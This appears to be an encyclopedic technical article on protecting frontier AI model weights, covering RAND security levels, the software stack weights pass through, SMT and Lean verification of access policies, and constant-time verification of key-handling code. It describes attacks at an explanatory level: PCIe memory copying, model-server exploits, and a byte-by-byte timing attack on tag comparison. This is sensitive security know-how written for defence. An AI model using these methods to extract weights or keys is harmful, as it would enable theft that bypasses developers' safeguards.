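# Security verification of code that protects frontier model weights

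## The code between an attacker and the weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the best systems of its time. Its weights can fill a terabyte or more, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Software controls who may read the weight files, decrypt them, load them into processors and send anything out of the building. Security verification means establishing, by mathematical proof or testing, that this software enforces the intended rules even when someone is trying to break it.

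Someone who steals a model's weights avoids nearly the whole cost of making it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American policy research organisation RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The thief also needs the architecture, the structure of the network before training, but may be able to infer it from the weights. The developer's monitoring and usage restrictions do not apply to the stolen copy.

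### Attackers and security levels

The usual terms for how much protection is enough come from the same report. RAND sorted attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by their people, time, money and prior access, and defined a security level to match each class.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
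| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer resources but significant access |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with the resources of a state |
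| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reproduces the attacker classes and renames the levels WSL1 through WSL5, to distinguish protecting weights from protecting research ideas. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) keeps the older label, SL5, for its draft requirements at the top level.

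The levels rest on expert judgement, mostly from 32 interviews. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND cautiously defines SL5 as the level at which a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations, and in 2024 it considered that level out of reach.

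The software requirements tighten from SL3 to SL5 in ways that reduce how much code and hardware someone has to examine. At SL3, code with access to the weights should offer only simple forms of access and contain as little outside code as possible. At SL4, the defender stops relying on software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. SL5 adds formal verification of key hardware components.

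### The path of a weight file

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, divides an AI data centre into zones, including zones for storage, computing, and authenticating users and administrators. Model weights are loaded from the storage zone into fast memory beside the AI chips. Designs vary, but the weights typically pass through the following software.

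The file is stored encrypted with a short secret called the data key. RAND asks for encryption of at least 256-bit strength from SL2 upward, with the keys kept in a separate key management system. An attacker who breaks into only the storage server therefore gets a file he cannot read. The greater danger at this stage is forgotten copies, such as training checkpoints, backups or a researcher's temporary duplicate, which may lack the main copy's protection.

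Next, a person or an automated job requests the model, and an access check compares the requester's identity with a set of rules. A flaw in this check can let in an unauthorised requester, and every later component will then treat that requester as authorised. Access control can also fail when the program itself has no bug. In a 2023 incident listed by RAND, Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including keys and passwords, without anyone having to break encryption, because an access token had wider permissions than intended.

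If the check succeeds, the key service releases the data key to the machine that will run the model. A flaw in this service exposes that key and possibly the keys to every other model it manages. Some organisations also keep "break glass" accounts, which give access to all the relevant keys in an emergency and bypass many of the normal defences. An attacker can also tamper with the key generator so that its output becomes predictable, while the encryption still appears to users to work normally.

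The loader then reads the encrypted file and decrypts the weights with the key. For a while it holds both the key and the plaintext weights, so a flaw in the loader can expose either. Libraries at this stage are large and accept complicated input. In December 2023, researchers disclosed a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library for loading and running models. The library failed to restrict its input, which let an attacker run code remotely.

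The loader runs on the host operating system, which controls the memory of every program on the server. An attacker who takes over the operating system's core can read the loader's memory, including the key. In a cloud, the operating system usually runs on a hypervisor, software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, and compromising the hypervisor exposes all of them. Firmware, the code built into the hardware, starts before both. PixieFail, a set of flaws disclosed in January 2024, affected the networking code in a common open-source version of the firmware that boots a computer. An attacker on the local network could use the flaws to run code on the machine. Because many manufacturers had built the same code into their products, each had to issue its own fix.

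The accelerator, usually a graphics processor (GPU), has its own firmware and a driver on the host. The driver and firmware move the weights from host memory over PCIe, the connection between the main processor and the accelerator, into the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that the weights then stay there in plaintext for as long as the service runs, because the chip has to read them for every answer. It cites TunnelS, an attack in which an intruder with driver-level access copied accelerator memory at high speed through idle PCIe capacity without interrupting the model. Another attack, Hermes, rebuilt a neural network without loss from recorded PCIe traffic alone. A flaw at this layer therefore exposes the weights in bulk, and the attacker doesn't need the key. LeftoverLocals, a smaller flaw from January 2024, let one program extract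 another's private GPU memory, which might include weights.

The last component is the serving program, which accepts prompts from users, runs the model and returns answers. It needs access to the weights and has more contact with outsiders than any of the other components. A user who can make it run their own code gains the same access. ShellTorch, an exploit against the model server TorchServe, let attackers do this.

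### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base of a security claim is the hardware and software whose failure would break the claim. A component is "trusted" if the claim depends on it, even if the component is unreliable. On an ordinary server, the claim that outsiders cannot obtain the weights depends on the access check, the key service, the loader, the operating system, the hypervisor, the driver, several sets of firmware, the serving program and the chips they run on. One exploitable flaw in any of these may be enough to expose the weights. The storage server is not on the list as long as it handles only ciphertext, which is a large part of the reason for encrypting the file.

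Which components must be trusted depends on the security claim. CloakLM, built by Jain and colleagues, scatters the weights across accelerator memory so that raw copies of that memory are hard to reassemble. It defends against neighbouring machines and people tapping the hardware, but it relies on the model provider's own operating system, drivers and runtime. Jain and colleagues say that an attacker in full control of the host operating system, hypervisor or firmware could defeat it. Trusted execution environments, hardware-isolated areas meant to keep data even from the machine's operator, aim to remove the need to trust the hypervisor and the cloud company. Thiergart and colleagues go further and want accelerators that protect the weights even on a compromised host. Such designs shift trust to the chip, its firmware and the manufacturer of both, so a vendor's statement that a product "protects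 the weights" means little without a list of what must still be trusted.

### Proofs and tests

Three properties cover much of what a defender wants to know about this code. First, only authorised requests should succeed. The access check and the key service enforce this, as does the operating system when it keeps programs out of each other's memory. Second, secrets should not affect what outsiders observe, including a program's answers and how long it takes to return them. Third, only approved code should run, because even a flawless access check gives no protection once an attacker has replaced it.

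A specification states precisely what the code must do or must never do. An engineer can test for violations by running the code on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the correct ones. Formal verification instead produces a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification for every input that the model of the system allows.

Code can appear to implement a security rule exactly and still break it. Suppose a service lets a client read from a region of memory *L* bytes long. The client gives a starting offset *o* and a length *n*, and the rule is that *o* + *n* must not exceed *L*. The programmer writes that comparison using 64-bit whole numbers, which wrap round to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. An attacker asks for *o* = 2⁶⁴ − 1000 and *n* = 1001. The true sum is far above *L*, but the computed sum is 1, so the check passes. When the program adds the offset to the region's address,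 that sum wraps too, and the read begins 1,000 bytes before the permitted region, where a data key might be stored.

If *L* is a million bytes, only about one in 18 trillion randomly chosen pairs triggers this fault. A tester who knows to try values near the top of the range will find it in minutes, but other testers may never see it. The specification to be proved is that for all *o* and *n* from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1, if the code accepts the request, then the true sum is at most *L*. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints can be satisfied, searches for a pair that the code accepts but that violates the specification, and finds one. The programmer changes the check to *n* ≤ *L* and *o* ≤ *L* − *n*, where nothing can wrap, and the solver reports that no such pair exists. This result covers all 2¹²⁸ combinations, which would take about 10²² years to test individually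 at a billion a second.

The proof establishes only the property it states. It does not show that *L* was the right limit, that the compiler translated the check faithfully, or that the processor behaves as the model assumes. It also does not rule out leaking secrets through timing, which requires a different kind of specification, called noninterference. Noninterference requires that any two runs with the same public inputs but different secrets look identical to an outside observer. An ordinary test examines one run at a time, so it can pass even when the code leaks the secret.

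### Why the key is the better target

A model with a trillion one-byte parameters has 8 × 10¹² bits of weights, and the data key that encrypts them has 256 bits. The table shows how long an attacker would need to collect the weights or the key through a leak with a constant rate.

| Speed of the leak | Data key | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| One bit a day | 256 days | 22 billion years |
| One bit a second | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 250,000 years |
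| One million bits a second | Under a millisecond | 93 days |
| One billion bits a second | Under a microsecond | 2 hours 13 minutes |

The slow rows are the relevant ones for side channels, which are unintended signals such as running time, power consumption or radio emission. RAND reports that many consider it infeasible to leak full weights this way, because the file is so large and the channel so slow, but that the same channel can leak a decryption key. Because compressed copies with four bits per weight perform decently, and a quarter of some models might already be dangerous, RAND advises defenders to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller than the real one. A file ten times smaller would still take about 25,000 years to leak at one bit a second.

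An attacker who already holds the encrypted file needs only the key. The 32-byte key is useless without the file, and obtaining the file requires a bulk transfer. But ciphertext often passes through backup and storage systems with weaker defences, because their owners regard it as safe. Replacing the key after the file is stolen does not help, because the old key still decrypts the stolen copy.

The attacker may not need all 256 bits of the key. Once he has 200 of them, 2⁵⁶ possibilities remain, and a cluster of machines testing a trillion per second could try them all in about 20 hours. Almost no leak is therefore small enough to ignore in code that handles keys. Capping outgoing traffic would not help, because the key is short enough to fit in one line of text. Such code needs proof that the key does not affect anything an outsider can measure.

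The serving stack is too large for anyone to promise that it has no flaws. But an intruder who gets into it still has to move an enormous file to steal the weights, so defenders can add a second line of defence by restricting how much data leaves. Thiergart and colleagues place a physical bandwidth limit at the boundary of the weight enclave, the isolated network zone for systems with direct access to the weights. The limit is intended to hold even when the other measures fail.

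## Proving who is allowed to read the weights

A request to read the weights must pass the access check before they can leave the enclave. The check uses a policy, a list of rules about who may do what to which files, and a policy engine, the program that applies those rules to each request. The rules may permit more than their owner intended, or the engine may apply them incorrectly. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), has published detailed work on both problems.

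### From rules to constraints

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, an AWS tool that checks access policies. Each request to AWS names a principal (the user or program asking), an action and a resource, and includes details such as the network it came from. A policy is a list of statements, each of which allows or denies certain combinations of these. AWS grants a request only if at least one statement allows it and none denies it, whatever order the statements are in.

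Zelkova turns the policy into a formula about an unknown request, with variables *p* for the principal, *a* for the action and *r* for the resource. A statement matches if *p*, *a* and *r* each equal one of the values it lists and all its conditions hold. Each condition needs two variables, one for whether the request contains the relevant field and one for the field's value. The policy allows a request exactly when at least one allow statement matches and no deny statement does.

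The user writes a second policy that sets the outer limit of acceptable access. An SMT solver then searches for a request that the real policy allows and the limit does not. If the solver proves that no such request exists, the real policy stays within the limit. Some AWS customers had previously searched their policies for suspicious patterns, such as a wildcard in the list of principals, but that method ignores how statements interact. Others had tried to list every possible request but soon found that there were too many.

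Wildcards make the general problem very hard, because a pattern such as "weights/\*" stands for an unlimited number of file names. Real policies are mostly easy to check, though. Backes and colleagues timed a million randomly selected questions and found that Zelkova answered 99% of them within 160 milliseconds. Zelkova runs several solvers at once and takes the first answer. If they all run out of time, or the policy contains something Zelkova cannot translate, it returns "unknown", which a cautious defender should treat as a failed check.

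AWS uses Zelkova to warn customers when a storage area is open to the public, and to audit its own internal accounts, including the policies on encryption keys. Zelkova handles over a billion solver queries a day, according to the abstract of a later talk, AWS's *Zelkova*. Outside Amazon, Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov (2023), in *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification*, encoded AWS policies for the solver Z3 to show that their company's own staff could not read customer data. A model developer worried about insiders would similarly want to know whether its own staff can read the weights.

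### An example with two rules

Suppose a developer's storage policy has two allow rules. A machine is attested when a signed hardware report proves which software it is running.

| Rule | Principal | Action | Files | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inference role | Read | weights/\* | The machine is attested |
| 2 | Backup role | Read | All storage | None |

The developer wants to know whether any unattested request can read weights. Writing *h* for "the request contains an attestation field" and *t* for "that field is true", the rules become:

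```
R1:  p = inference  and  a = read  and  r begins with "weights/"  and  h  and  t
R2:  p = backup     and  a = read
```

The solver looks for values that satisfy this combination:

```
(R1 or R2)  and  a = read  and  r begins with "weights/"  and  not (h and t)
```

R1 cannot produce a counterexample, because it requires both *h* and *t*, which the last part forbids. R2 places no limit on *r*, *h* or *t*, so the solver can return a counterexample such as *p* = backup, *a* = read, *r* = "weights/model-1", *h* = false. This means the backup role can read the weights from a machine that has never proved what it is running. Each rule looks sensible alone, and different teams may well have written them. The 2018 version of Zelkova would have reported only that the policy exceeded its limit, though Backes and colleagues planned to show users the offending request later.

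If the files are encrypted, the developer should also check whether any unattested request can obtain the data key from the key service. The backup role's broad permissions may extend to keys.

One repair is to exclude the weights from rule 2, which leaves them without backups. Another is to add a rule that denies everyone read access to "weights/\*" unless *h* and *t* are both true. AWS's *Access Control Verification for Everyone* (2020) shows the same pattern, in which one statement allows a customer to read some files and another denies every request from outside a particular private network. The deny rule blocks every read of the weights that fails either condition, so the solver reports that the policy allows no such read. This stays true if somebody later adds a third allow rule. With this repair, the backup job must also run on an attested machine.

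Small changes in wording can reintroduce the flaw. Some conditions in AWS's policy language hold when the field they test is missing, and Backes and colleagues give an example in which such a condition lets anyone send messages to a queue meant to accept them from a single source. If rule 1 used such a condition, it would mean "if there is an attestation field, it must be true", and a request with no attestation field would pass. A person reading the policy could easily miss this, but the solver would find it because *h* and *t* are separate variables.

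The example also assumes that both rules are in one policy, but in AWS one policy may be attached to the storage and another to the role. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) shows that checking the policies separately and combining the answers gives wrong results. In the paper's example, a role in one customer's account tries to read files in another's. The policy on the files names only the first account, not the role. If that account's administrator has given the role permission in a separate policy, AWS allows the request, even though someone who analyzed the file policy alone would conclude that the role has no access. A developer who shares weights with a partner's account in this way lets the partner's administrator choose who reads them.

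Barnett and colleagues built a model that follows such delegation. They compared it with the real AWS engine on about 1,500 combinations of policies and requests, and the results matched every time. The tests also exposed two cases that the official documentation did not cover. Amazon now uses the model to list every principal that can reach some of its most sensitive data, such as payment and health records. The engine's code is closed, so outsiders have to rely on Amazon's account of the comparison.

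### Cedar: checking the engine as well

Cedar is an open-source policy language from AWS. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) explains that the language's rules either permit or forbid a request. As in AWS's older language, a request is allowed only if a permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does. Cedar leaves out general loops and other features that are hard to analyse, so every valid policy can be translated exactly into a kind of formula that a solver can, in principle, always decide. Translating and solving questions about the paper's example policies took 75 milliseconds on average.

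The program that does the translation can itself have bugs. In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) used the Lean proof assistant to prove that several of these analyses give correct answers. This is difficult partly because a solver's raw counterexample can describe an impossible situation, such as a group that contains itself, and the software has to turn it into a request that could really occur. Modelling five analyses that AWS uses and proving them correct took one working day, because Torlak had already proved the components they share. The solver remains in the trusted computing base, so a solver bug could still hide a violation.

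AWS wrote two versions of the engine: a short, readable model in Lean and the production code in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. According to *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024), the part that evaluates rules and makes decisions takes 897 lines in the model and 4,877 in Rust. Including the validator, which checks policies for errors before use, the model has 1,673 lines and the proofs about it have 5,714. The proofs show, among other things, that a request matching a forbid rule is always denied, that no request succeeds without a matching permit rule, that the order of the rules makes no difference, and that the engine always finishes.

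These proofs concern the Lean model, which does not run in production. To connect it to the Rust code, AWS generates random policies, data and requests, runs both versions and looks for different answers. Each test runs for six hours a day, and most get through millions of inputs in that time. AWS also tests some properties of the Rust code directly, mainly for parts such as the parser that have no Lean model. Disselkoen and colleagues reported 25 bugs:

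| Method | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Proving properties of the validator in Lean | 4 |
| Comparing Rust and Lean decisions on requests | 6 |
| Comparing the Rust and Lean validators | 4 |
| Printing a policy and parsing it back | 6 |
| The same, after automatic formatting | 2 |
| Running policies that the validator had accepted | 3 |

In one case, the Rust code accepted network addresses containing octal (base 8) numbers and the Lean model rejected them. Some software reads "010" as octal, meaning 8, and other software reads it as 10, so two components could attribute the same request to different networks. In another case the error was in the Lean model, which rejected "::", a valid address in the newer IPv6 format.

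### Why comparison is weaker than proof

The comparison covers only the inputs that the generator produces. Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that their tests missed. One was an error in the Rust evaluator's "in" operation that no generated input triggered. Cedar rules use "in" to check whether a user belongs to a group, such as the inference servers, so a mistake there can give the wrong users access. Another bug made the validator run forever on certain inputs. The Lean proof work exposed it, because Lean requires a proof that each function finishes.

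Random tests would probably miss a rare fault, as with the offset check that wrapped round to zero. If one input in a trillion triggers the fault and the tests try ten million inputs a day, they would take about 270 years on average to find it. But an attacker can read the open-source code and construct an input that triggers it.

The quality of the inputs matters as much as their number. In a typical run of one early generator, 35.5% of the conditions were just "true" or "false", so they exercised almost none of the evaluator. A later generator reduced the share to 9.7%. Ng, Mittelman and colleagues (2026) report in *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* that Cedar's handwritten generator took about six months and 5,400 lines of code to reach a working draft, then needed 152 changes over the next 41 months. They derived a new generator automatically from a formal description of valid policies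 and proved facts about its output. For example, at least 27% of the schemas it generates (descriptions of an application's users, actions and resources) contain more than one kind of request, if the settings allow it. Such a proof makes the sample more trustworthy, but inputs outside the sample remain untested.

AWS did not prove the Rust code itself because, in 2024, Disselkoen and colleagues judged that the available tools could not handle much of Rust's standard library, supported only some ways of writing code and had trouble with large programs. They also considered compiling the Lean model to C and running it in production, but rejected this because few programmers know Lean, faults would be hard to trace, and a compiler bug could introduce memory errors. Their judgement about Rust tools may be going out of date for small components. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software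 with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) applies one of the tools they had ruled out to encryption code.

### Two-person approval

A developer may require two people to approve any export of weights, so that one corrupt or deceived employee is not enough. This can be specified and checked like any other rule. Cedar has no operator for counting approvals, but the application can put two named fields, *first* and *second*, into the details of the request. The specification is then:

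> Whenever the policy allows a request to export weights, *first* and *second* are different members of the custodians group, and neither is the requester.

If the programmer's rule checks only that both approver fields name custodians, the solver can return a request in which Alice appears in both. Once the programmer fixes that, the solver can return a request in which Bob is both the requester and one of the two approvers. Some organisations would accept this because two people have still agreed, but others want two approvers besides the requester, so the programmer has to specify which rule applies.

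It is safer to write this as a forbid rule that blocks every export unless the approvals are present. The Lean proof that forbid rules always override permit rules then guarantees, for the formal model, that no permit rule added later can bypass the approvals, not even a "break glass" rule for emergencies. Any emergency exception has to go into the forbid rule itself, and the solver will report it as a violation until someone adds it to the specification too.

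A Cedar policy alone cannot fully enforce two-person approval. Cedar decides each request separately and does not remember earlier ones, so it cannot ensure that an approval is used only once. The application has to tie each approval to a particular model, requester and time and cancel it after use, and the code that does this needs to be verified separately.

### What a policy proof assumes

A proof about a policy applies only to programs that check the policy. Cutler and colleagues describe how an application calls the Cedar engine before each protected operation, usually with a single line of code. A debugging tool that opens the weight files directly, without this call, exposes the weights even though the proof is still correct. Developers can reduce this risk by limiting the number of places where the call could be missing. The key service is a good place to put the call, since every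 way of getting the plaintext weights requires the data key.

The proof also assumes that the contents of the request are accurate. The solver treats the inference role as only a name, and an intruder with that role's stolen credentials sends requests that look the same as genuine ones. The attestation field is also just a value, which other software must set correctly after checking the hardware report. In Cedar, the application also supplies the group membership data. If it fails to remove a former employee from the custodians, the engine will apply the policy correctly and still accept that person's approval.

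Finally, the solver checks only the property it is given. The check in the two-rule example covers files whose names begin with "weights/", so it would miss a training checkpoint saved under "scratch/". Because of such omissions, formal verification does not eliminate the risk that a gap in a policy will authorise an AI agent to do something its designers never intended. Byron Cook, who leads formal verification work at AWS, overstated the case when he said that it does, in an interview for Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*.

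Tools can help owners notice what they forgot to specify. Torlak's analyses found possible mistakes in three of eight sets of example policies. AWS's Access Analyzer reverses the order of an ordinary check. According to AWS, it first works out what access a policy gives, and the owner then decides which parts are intended. In the two-rule example, its list of who can read the weights would include the backup role even if nobody had thought to ask about backups, but someone would still have to recognise that entry as a mistake.

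## Constant-time verification of code that handles keys

Software can make the right access decision and still leak a secret if the time it takes depends on that secret. Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that an attacker could recover secret keys by timing the calculations that used them. Researchers later did this over a network against OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The main software defence is constant-time code, in which branches, memory addresses and the inputs to variable-time instructions do not depend on secrets.

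### A comparison that stops too early

Suppose the key service releases a data key only if the request carries the correct tag. The tag is a 16-byte value calculated from the request and a secret that the service shares with authorised machines. An attacker who lacks the secret has to guess the tag for his own request, and there are 2¹²⁸ possibilities. The service calculates the expected tag and compares it with the one it received:

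```
for i = 0 to 15:
    if received[i] != expected[i]: return false
return true
```

The function returns at the first wrong byte. If the first byte is right, the loop runs at least once more and the rejection arrives slightly later. The attacker sends a request with each of the 256 possible first bytes, keeps the one that took longest, and repeats the process for the next byte. Finding all 16 bytes takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses. Measurements are noisy, so the attacker has to repeat each guess. Repeating each one 10,000 times takes about 41 million requests, or about 11 hours at a thousand requests per second.

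The repaired version combines all the byte differences before making one final test:

```
diff = 0
for i = 0 to 15:
    diff = diff OR (received[i] XOR expected[i])
return (diff == 0)
```

XOR gives zero only when two bytes are equal, and OR preserves any difference already found. The loop always runs 16 times, so the attacker learns only whether the whole tag was right. Both versions return the same answer for every pair of tags, so a tester who checks only the answers cannot tell the versions apart.

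Programmers often get such repairs wrong. *Verifying Constant-Time Implementations* (Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of s2n, Amazon's library for encrypted connections. Soon after its release, Amazon issued two patches against timing attacks, and the second fixed a flaw that arose from the first. Extensive code review and testing had missed both flaws.

### What constant time means

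The formal definition uses a leakage trace, a list of everything the attacker might observe while the program runs. The leakage model determines what goes on the list. The usual model records which way each branch goes and which memory addresses the program reads or writes, but not the values stored there. Addresses matter because processors keep recently used memory in a fast cache, so an attacker's program on the same machine can time its own memory accesses to work out which addresses another program used. Stricter models also record the operands of instructions whose running time depends on them, such as division on many processors.

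Write *p* for the public inputs, *k* for the secret ones and *T*(*p*, *k*) for the leakage trace. A program is constant-time if any two starting states with equal public inputs produce identical sequences of branches, addresses and variable-time operations:

> For all *p*, *k*₁ and *k*₂: *T*(*p*, *k*₁) = *T*(*p*, *k*₂).

A constant-time program can still take longer to process a longer message if the message's length is public.

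Almeida and colleagues use a function that copies part of an array from a secret starting position to show why the choice of leakage model matters. The first version checks whether each byte lies in the part to be copied and branches on the result, so the branches reveal the position. The second version replaces the branch with arithmetic, but the address it writes to still depends on how many bytes it has already copied. It also calculates a remainder, which some processors do with a variable-time division. The third version goes through every output position for each input byte and is safe under all three models, provided the remaining operations take fixed time. It is also much slower, taking 100,000 inner-loop steps to copy 100 bytes from an array of 1,000.

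Constant time is a form of noninterference that treats the leakage trace as output visible to the attacker, so checking it also requires comparing two runs. Suppose the attacker sends a tag beginning 5A 10. If the expected tag begins with 33, the first comparison function exits after comparing one byte. If the expected tag begins with 5A 77, it exits after comparing two. The leak is visible only when the two traces are compared.

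*Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2025) gives a version that examines one run at a time. It requires a single function *f* such that *T*(*p*, *k*) = *f*(*p*) for every *p* and *k*. The prover must choose *f* before knowing the secret, because if *f* could vary with *k*, it could contain the secret and every program would pass.

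### Results that are meant to be public

The strict definition rejects some safe code. After the repaired comparison, the service releases the key or refuses, depending on a result computed from the secret. This branch is safe because the requester learns the result anyway. Declassifying the result means marking it as public, so that the code may branch on it.

Almeida and colleagues handle this by comparing only runs that have the same public outputs. If *O*(*p*, *k*) is the public output, the requirement becomes:

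> Whenever *O*(*p*, *k*₁) = *O*(*p*, *k*₂), *T*(*p*, *k*₁) = *T*(*p*, *k*₂).

This rule still catches the faulty comparison. The expected tags beginning 33 and 5A 77 both lead to a refusal, so the outputs are equal, but the traces differ. The repaired version passes because all refusals have the same trace. The rule also permits a common shortcut. NaCl, another encryption library, checks a message's tag first and skips decryption if the tag is wrong.

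A developer can hide a real leak by declassifying too much. One OpenSSL function removes the padding from a decrypted message and must return the message's length, or an error if the padding is invalid. Almeida and colleagues proved that the function leaks nothing beyond that return value, but whether the value is safe to reveal depends on the program that calls it. In the Lucky 13 attack, researchers recovered data from encrypted connections because servers revealed through timing whether padding was valid.

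### Product programs

Almeida and colleagues built ct-verif, which turns the question about two runs into a question about one larger program, called a product program. The developer marks the public inputs and outputs in the C source. The tool compiles the source into the intermediate code of LLVM, a common compiler framework, and optimises it. It then makes a second copy of every variable and assumes that the public inputs are the same in both copies. Before each branch it adds an assertion that both copies take the same direction, and before each memory access an assertion that both use the same address. For the faulty comparison, the central assertion is:

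```
assert (received[i] != expected[i]) == (received[i] != expected2[i])
```

An SMT solver can make this assertion fail by choosing two expected tags that first differ from the received tag at different positions. If no assertion can fail, the program is constant-time under the model. The method is fast because constant-time programs must take the same path in both runs, so the product program has no more paths than the original. The two runs need separate paths only at branches that the developer has declared harmless because they depend on public outputs.

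Almeida and colleagues tested ct-verif on parts of OpenSSL, NaCl and several other libraries. Checking NaCl's implementation of the core of SHA-512, a standard hash function, took about four seconds after the tool built the product program. Checking an implementation of Curve25519, a widely used method for agreeing keys, took under eight minutes. They also verified a fixed-point arithmetic library of about 4,000 lines of C, although they had to write a fact about one loop by hand.

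When a tool verifies that code is constant-time, the result covers every input, but only for the code the tool analyzed. Almeida and colleagues verified about 1,000 lines of OpenSSL code that decrypts internet traffic, but excluded two assembly routines. One of them, an implementation of the standard cipher AES, used memory addresses that depended on secrets. Their tool checks LLVM code rather than the final machine code, and the prototype did not check for variable-time instructions. It also sometimes fails to verify safe programs, because its memory analysis cannot always separate public data from secret data stored in the same block.

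### Checking the compiled program

*Binsec/Rel* (Daniel, Bardin and Rezk, 2022) applies the same idea to x86 and ARM machine code. The tool uses relational symbolic execution, which runs the program on symbols that stand for unknown values. Each public input gets one symbol, and each secret input gets a pair, one for each of the two runs. The tool follows the machine instructions and builds a formula for every value they calculate. At each branch or memory access, it uses an SMT solver to check whether the two runs could differ. If they could, the solver returns two secrets that demonstrate the leak. At a branch that depends only on public data, the tool explores both directions.

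Most of the work went into making the method fast enough. A simple version queries the solver whenever a value read from memory might be secret. Daniel and colleagues instead tracked which values were secret as the program ran, which made the tool about 1,000 times faster.

The tool was tested on 338 samples of cryptographic code, totalling about 70,000 machine instructions. It explored 296 samples completely, each in under 20 minutes, and found no constant-time violations in them. It found violations in each of the other 42, which came from studies of known bugs. Three of these violations were new. Two of the three were in sorting functions that ct-verif had passed because the compiler introduced the leak after the stage that ct-verif checks.

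The 296 proofs apply only to fixed input sizes. For example, the test of the ChaCha20 cipher used a 256-byte message. The test of AES ran two rounds, while the full cipher has 10 to 14. A developer can often cover the sizes a program uses, but must choose them explicitly.

The search can fail to finish on larger cryptographic code. In *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates*, Adjonyo, Bardin and colleagues (2025) ran the tool's successor, Binsec/Rel2, on proposed digital signature schemes meant to resist quantum computers. They gave it 30 minutes per program and treated only one byte of the private key as unknown to make the search easier. It found real leaks but did not finish exploring any of the programs, so a program that raised no alert could still have leaks.

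Ledger, which makes hardware for storing cryptocurrency keys, has adapted Binsec for cryptographic libraries written in Rust. Its security team, Ledger Donjon (2024), calls the underlying check "perfectly sound", assuming that each instruction's running time does not depend on its operands. Soundness here means that the tool never passes code that leaks under its model. This guarantee holds only if the search finishes, so a developer should treat a timeout as a failed check.

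### Languages that track secrets

The programmer can also use a language that prevents most leaks. Every variable is labelled public or secret, and any value calculated from a secret is also secret. The compiler rejects any branch or memory address labelled secret. It does not need to compare two runs, because a value labelled public cannot depend on a secret.

FaCT and Jasmin are languages for cryptographic code. FaCT lets programmers write ordinary-looking branches on secrets, and its compiler converts them into branch-free code. Jasmin is closer to assembly language, which gives programmers control over speed, and its compiler has a machine-checked proof. *Constant time testing*, guidance from the software security company Trail of Bits, lists FaCT and ct-verif as tools for proving that code has no leaks.

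Label checking is quick, but it can reject safe code. In the fixed-point library that Almeida and colleagues verified, one loop stops when it reads a particular byte from an array. Every byte the loop reads before stopping is public, but the labels do not show this. ct-verif accepted the code, but a tool based only on labels would reject it. Developers also have to rewrite existing libraries in the new language, which is a lot of work for a team that relies on OpenSSL.

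Conoly and colleagues proved constant time at the level of machine code. They used Bedrock2, a simple language similar to C whose compiler is proved correct in the Rocq proof assistant, formerly called Coq. They added leakage traces to the formal definitions of the language and RISC-V machine code, then proved that the compiler preserves constant time. Their proofs about several core cryptographic routines therefore hold for the compiled code, and neither the compiler nor the source language is in the trusted computing base.

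A program can leave some details to the compiler, such as the address of temporary memory. Two runs on the same inputs can then have different traces, so the usual definition fails. The new definition solves this by allowing such choices to vary but forbidding the compiler from basing them on secrets. The proofs cover only programs that finish, and they do not yet extend to the design of the processor.

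### Marking secrets in a running program

ctgrind adapts an existing debugging tool, Valgrind, which warns programmers when a branch or memory address depends on memory they forgot to initialise. The tester marks the secret key as uninitialised and runs the program. Valgrind then tracks every value calculated from the key and reports any that affects a branch or an address. TIMECOP packages this method for testing large collections of cryptographic code.

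The tester needs only a compiled program and a short test that marks the secrets. The method checks only the paths that the test executes, so it can miss a leak in an error handler. It also produces false alarms, because it tracks whether a value came from a secret rather than whether the value varies with the secret.

Adjonyo and colleagues ran TIMECOP and three other tools in the same study, which covered 302 versions of 15 signature schemes. TIMECOP reported violations in every implementation it tested. In a small subset of programs the researchers checked by hand, 67% of its alerts were false, while all of Binsec/Rel2's were real. Many of the false alerts arose because TIMECOP had marked the whole private key file as secret, although the file also contains public data. Others came from code that draws random-looking values until one is suitable. The number of attempts depends on the secret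 but usually reveals nothing useful about it.

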